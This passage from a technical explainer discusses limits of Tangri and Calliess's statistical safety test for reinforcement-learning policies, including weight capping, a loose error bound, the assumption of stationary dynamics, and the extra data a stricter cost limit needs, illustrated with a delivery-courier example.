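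Tangri and Calliess propose a check for this. The average weight after capping should be 1, and a lower average means the cap has reduced some weights. The averages were 0.80 on HalfCheetahVelocity, 0.92 on PointGoal and 0.98 on IcyLake, so the assumption did not strictly hold in any of the tasks. In the courier example the average is 0.84. Their bound on the resulting error is too loose to show whether the error matters. If the average weight lost on HalfCheetahVelocity were the same at every step, then under the bound the test could underestimate the cost by about 20, four times the budget. The bound assumes the highest possible cost wherever the cap takes effect, so the actual error was probably much smaller. For these tasks, the evidence of safety comes more from the measured costs of the deployed policies than from the theorem.

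The last major assumption is that episodes are independent and that the real dynamics and starting states stay fixed. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many continuously operating systems do not meet it. A certificate applies only to the environment that produced the records. A courier with an expected cost of 0.04 may pass when the short route's collision probability is 0.20. If that probability later rises above 0.25, the courier is over budget, but records from before the change still support the pass.

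A firm that expects such a change can test against a stricter limit, but the test then needs more data. If the limit is 0.04, the courier that takes the short route 20% of the time has no margin below it and will probably never pass. The courier that takes it a sixth of the time can still pass, but with the best fixed stake it needs about 4,900 deliveries instead of 910.
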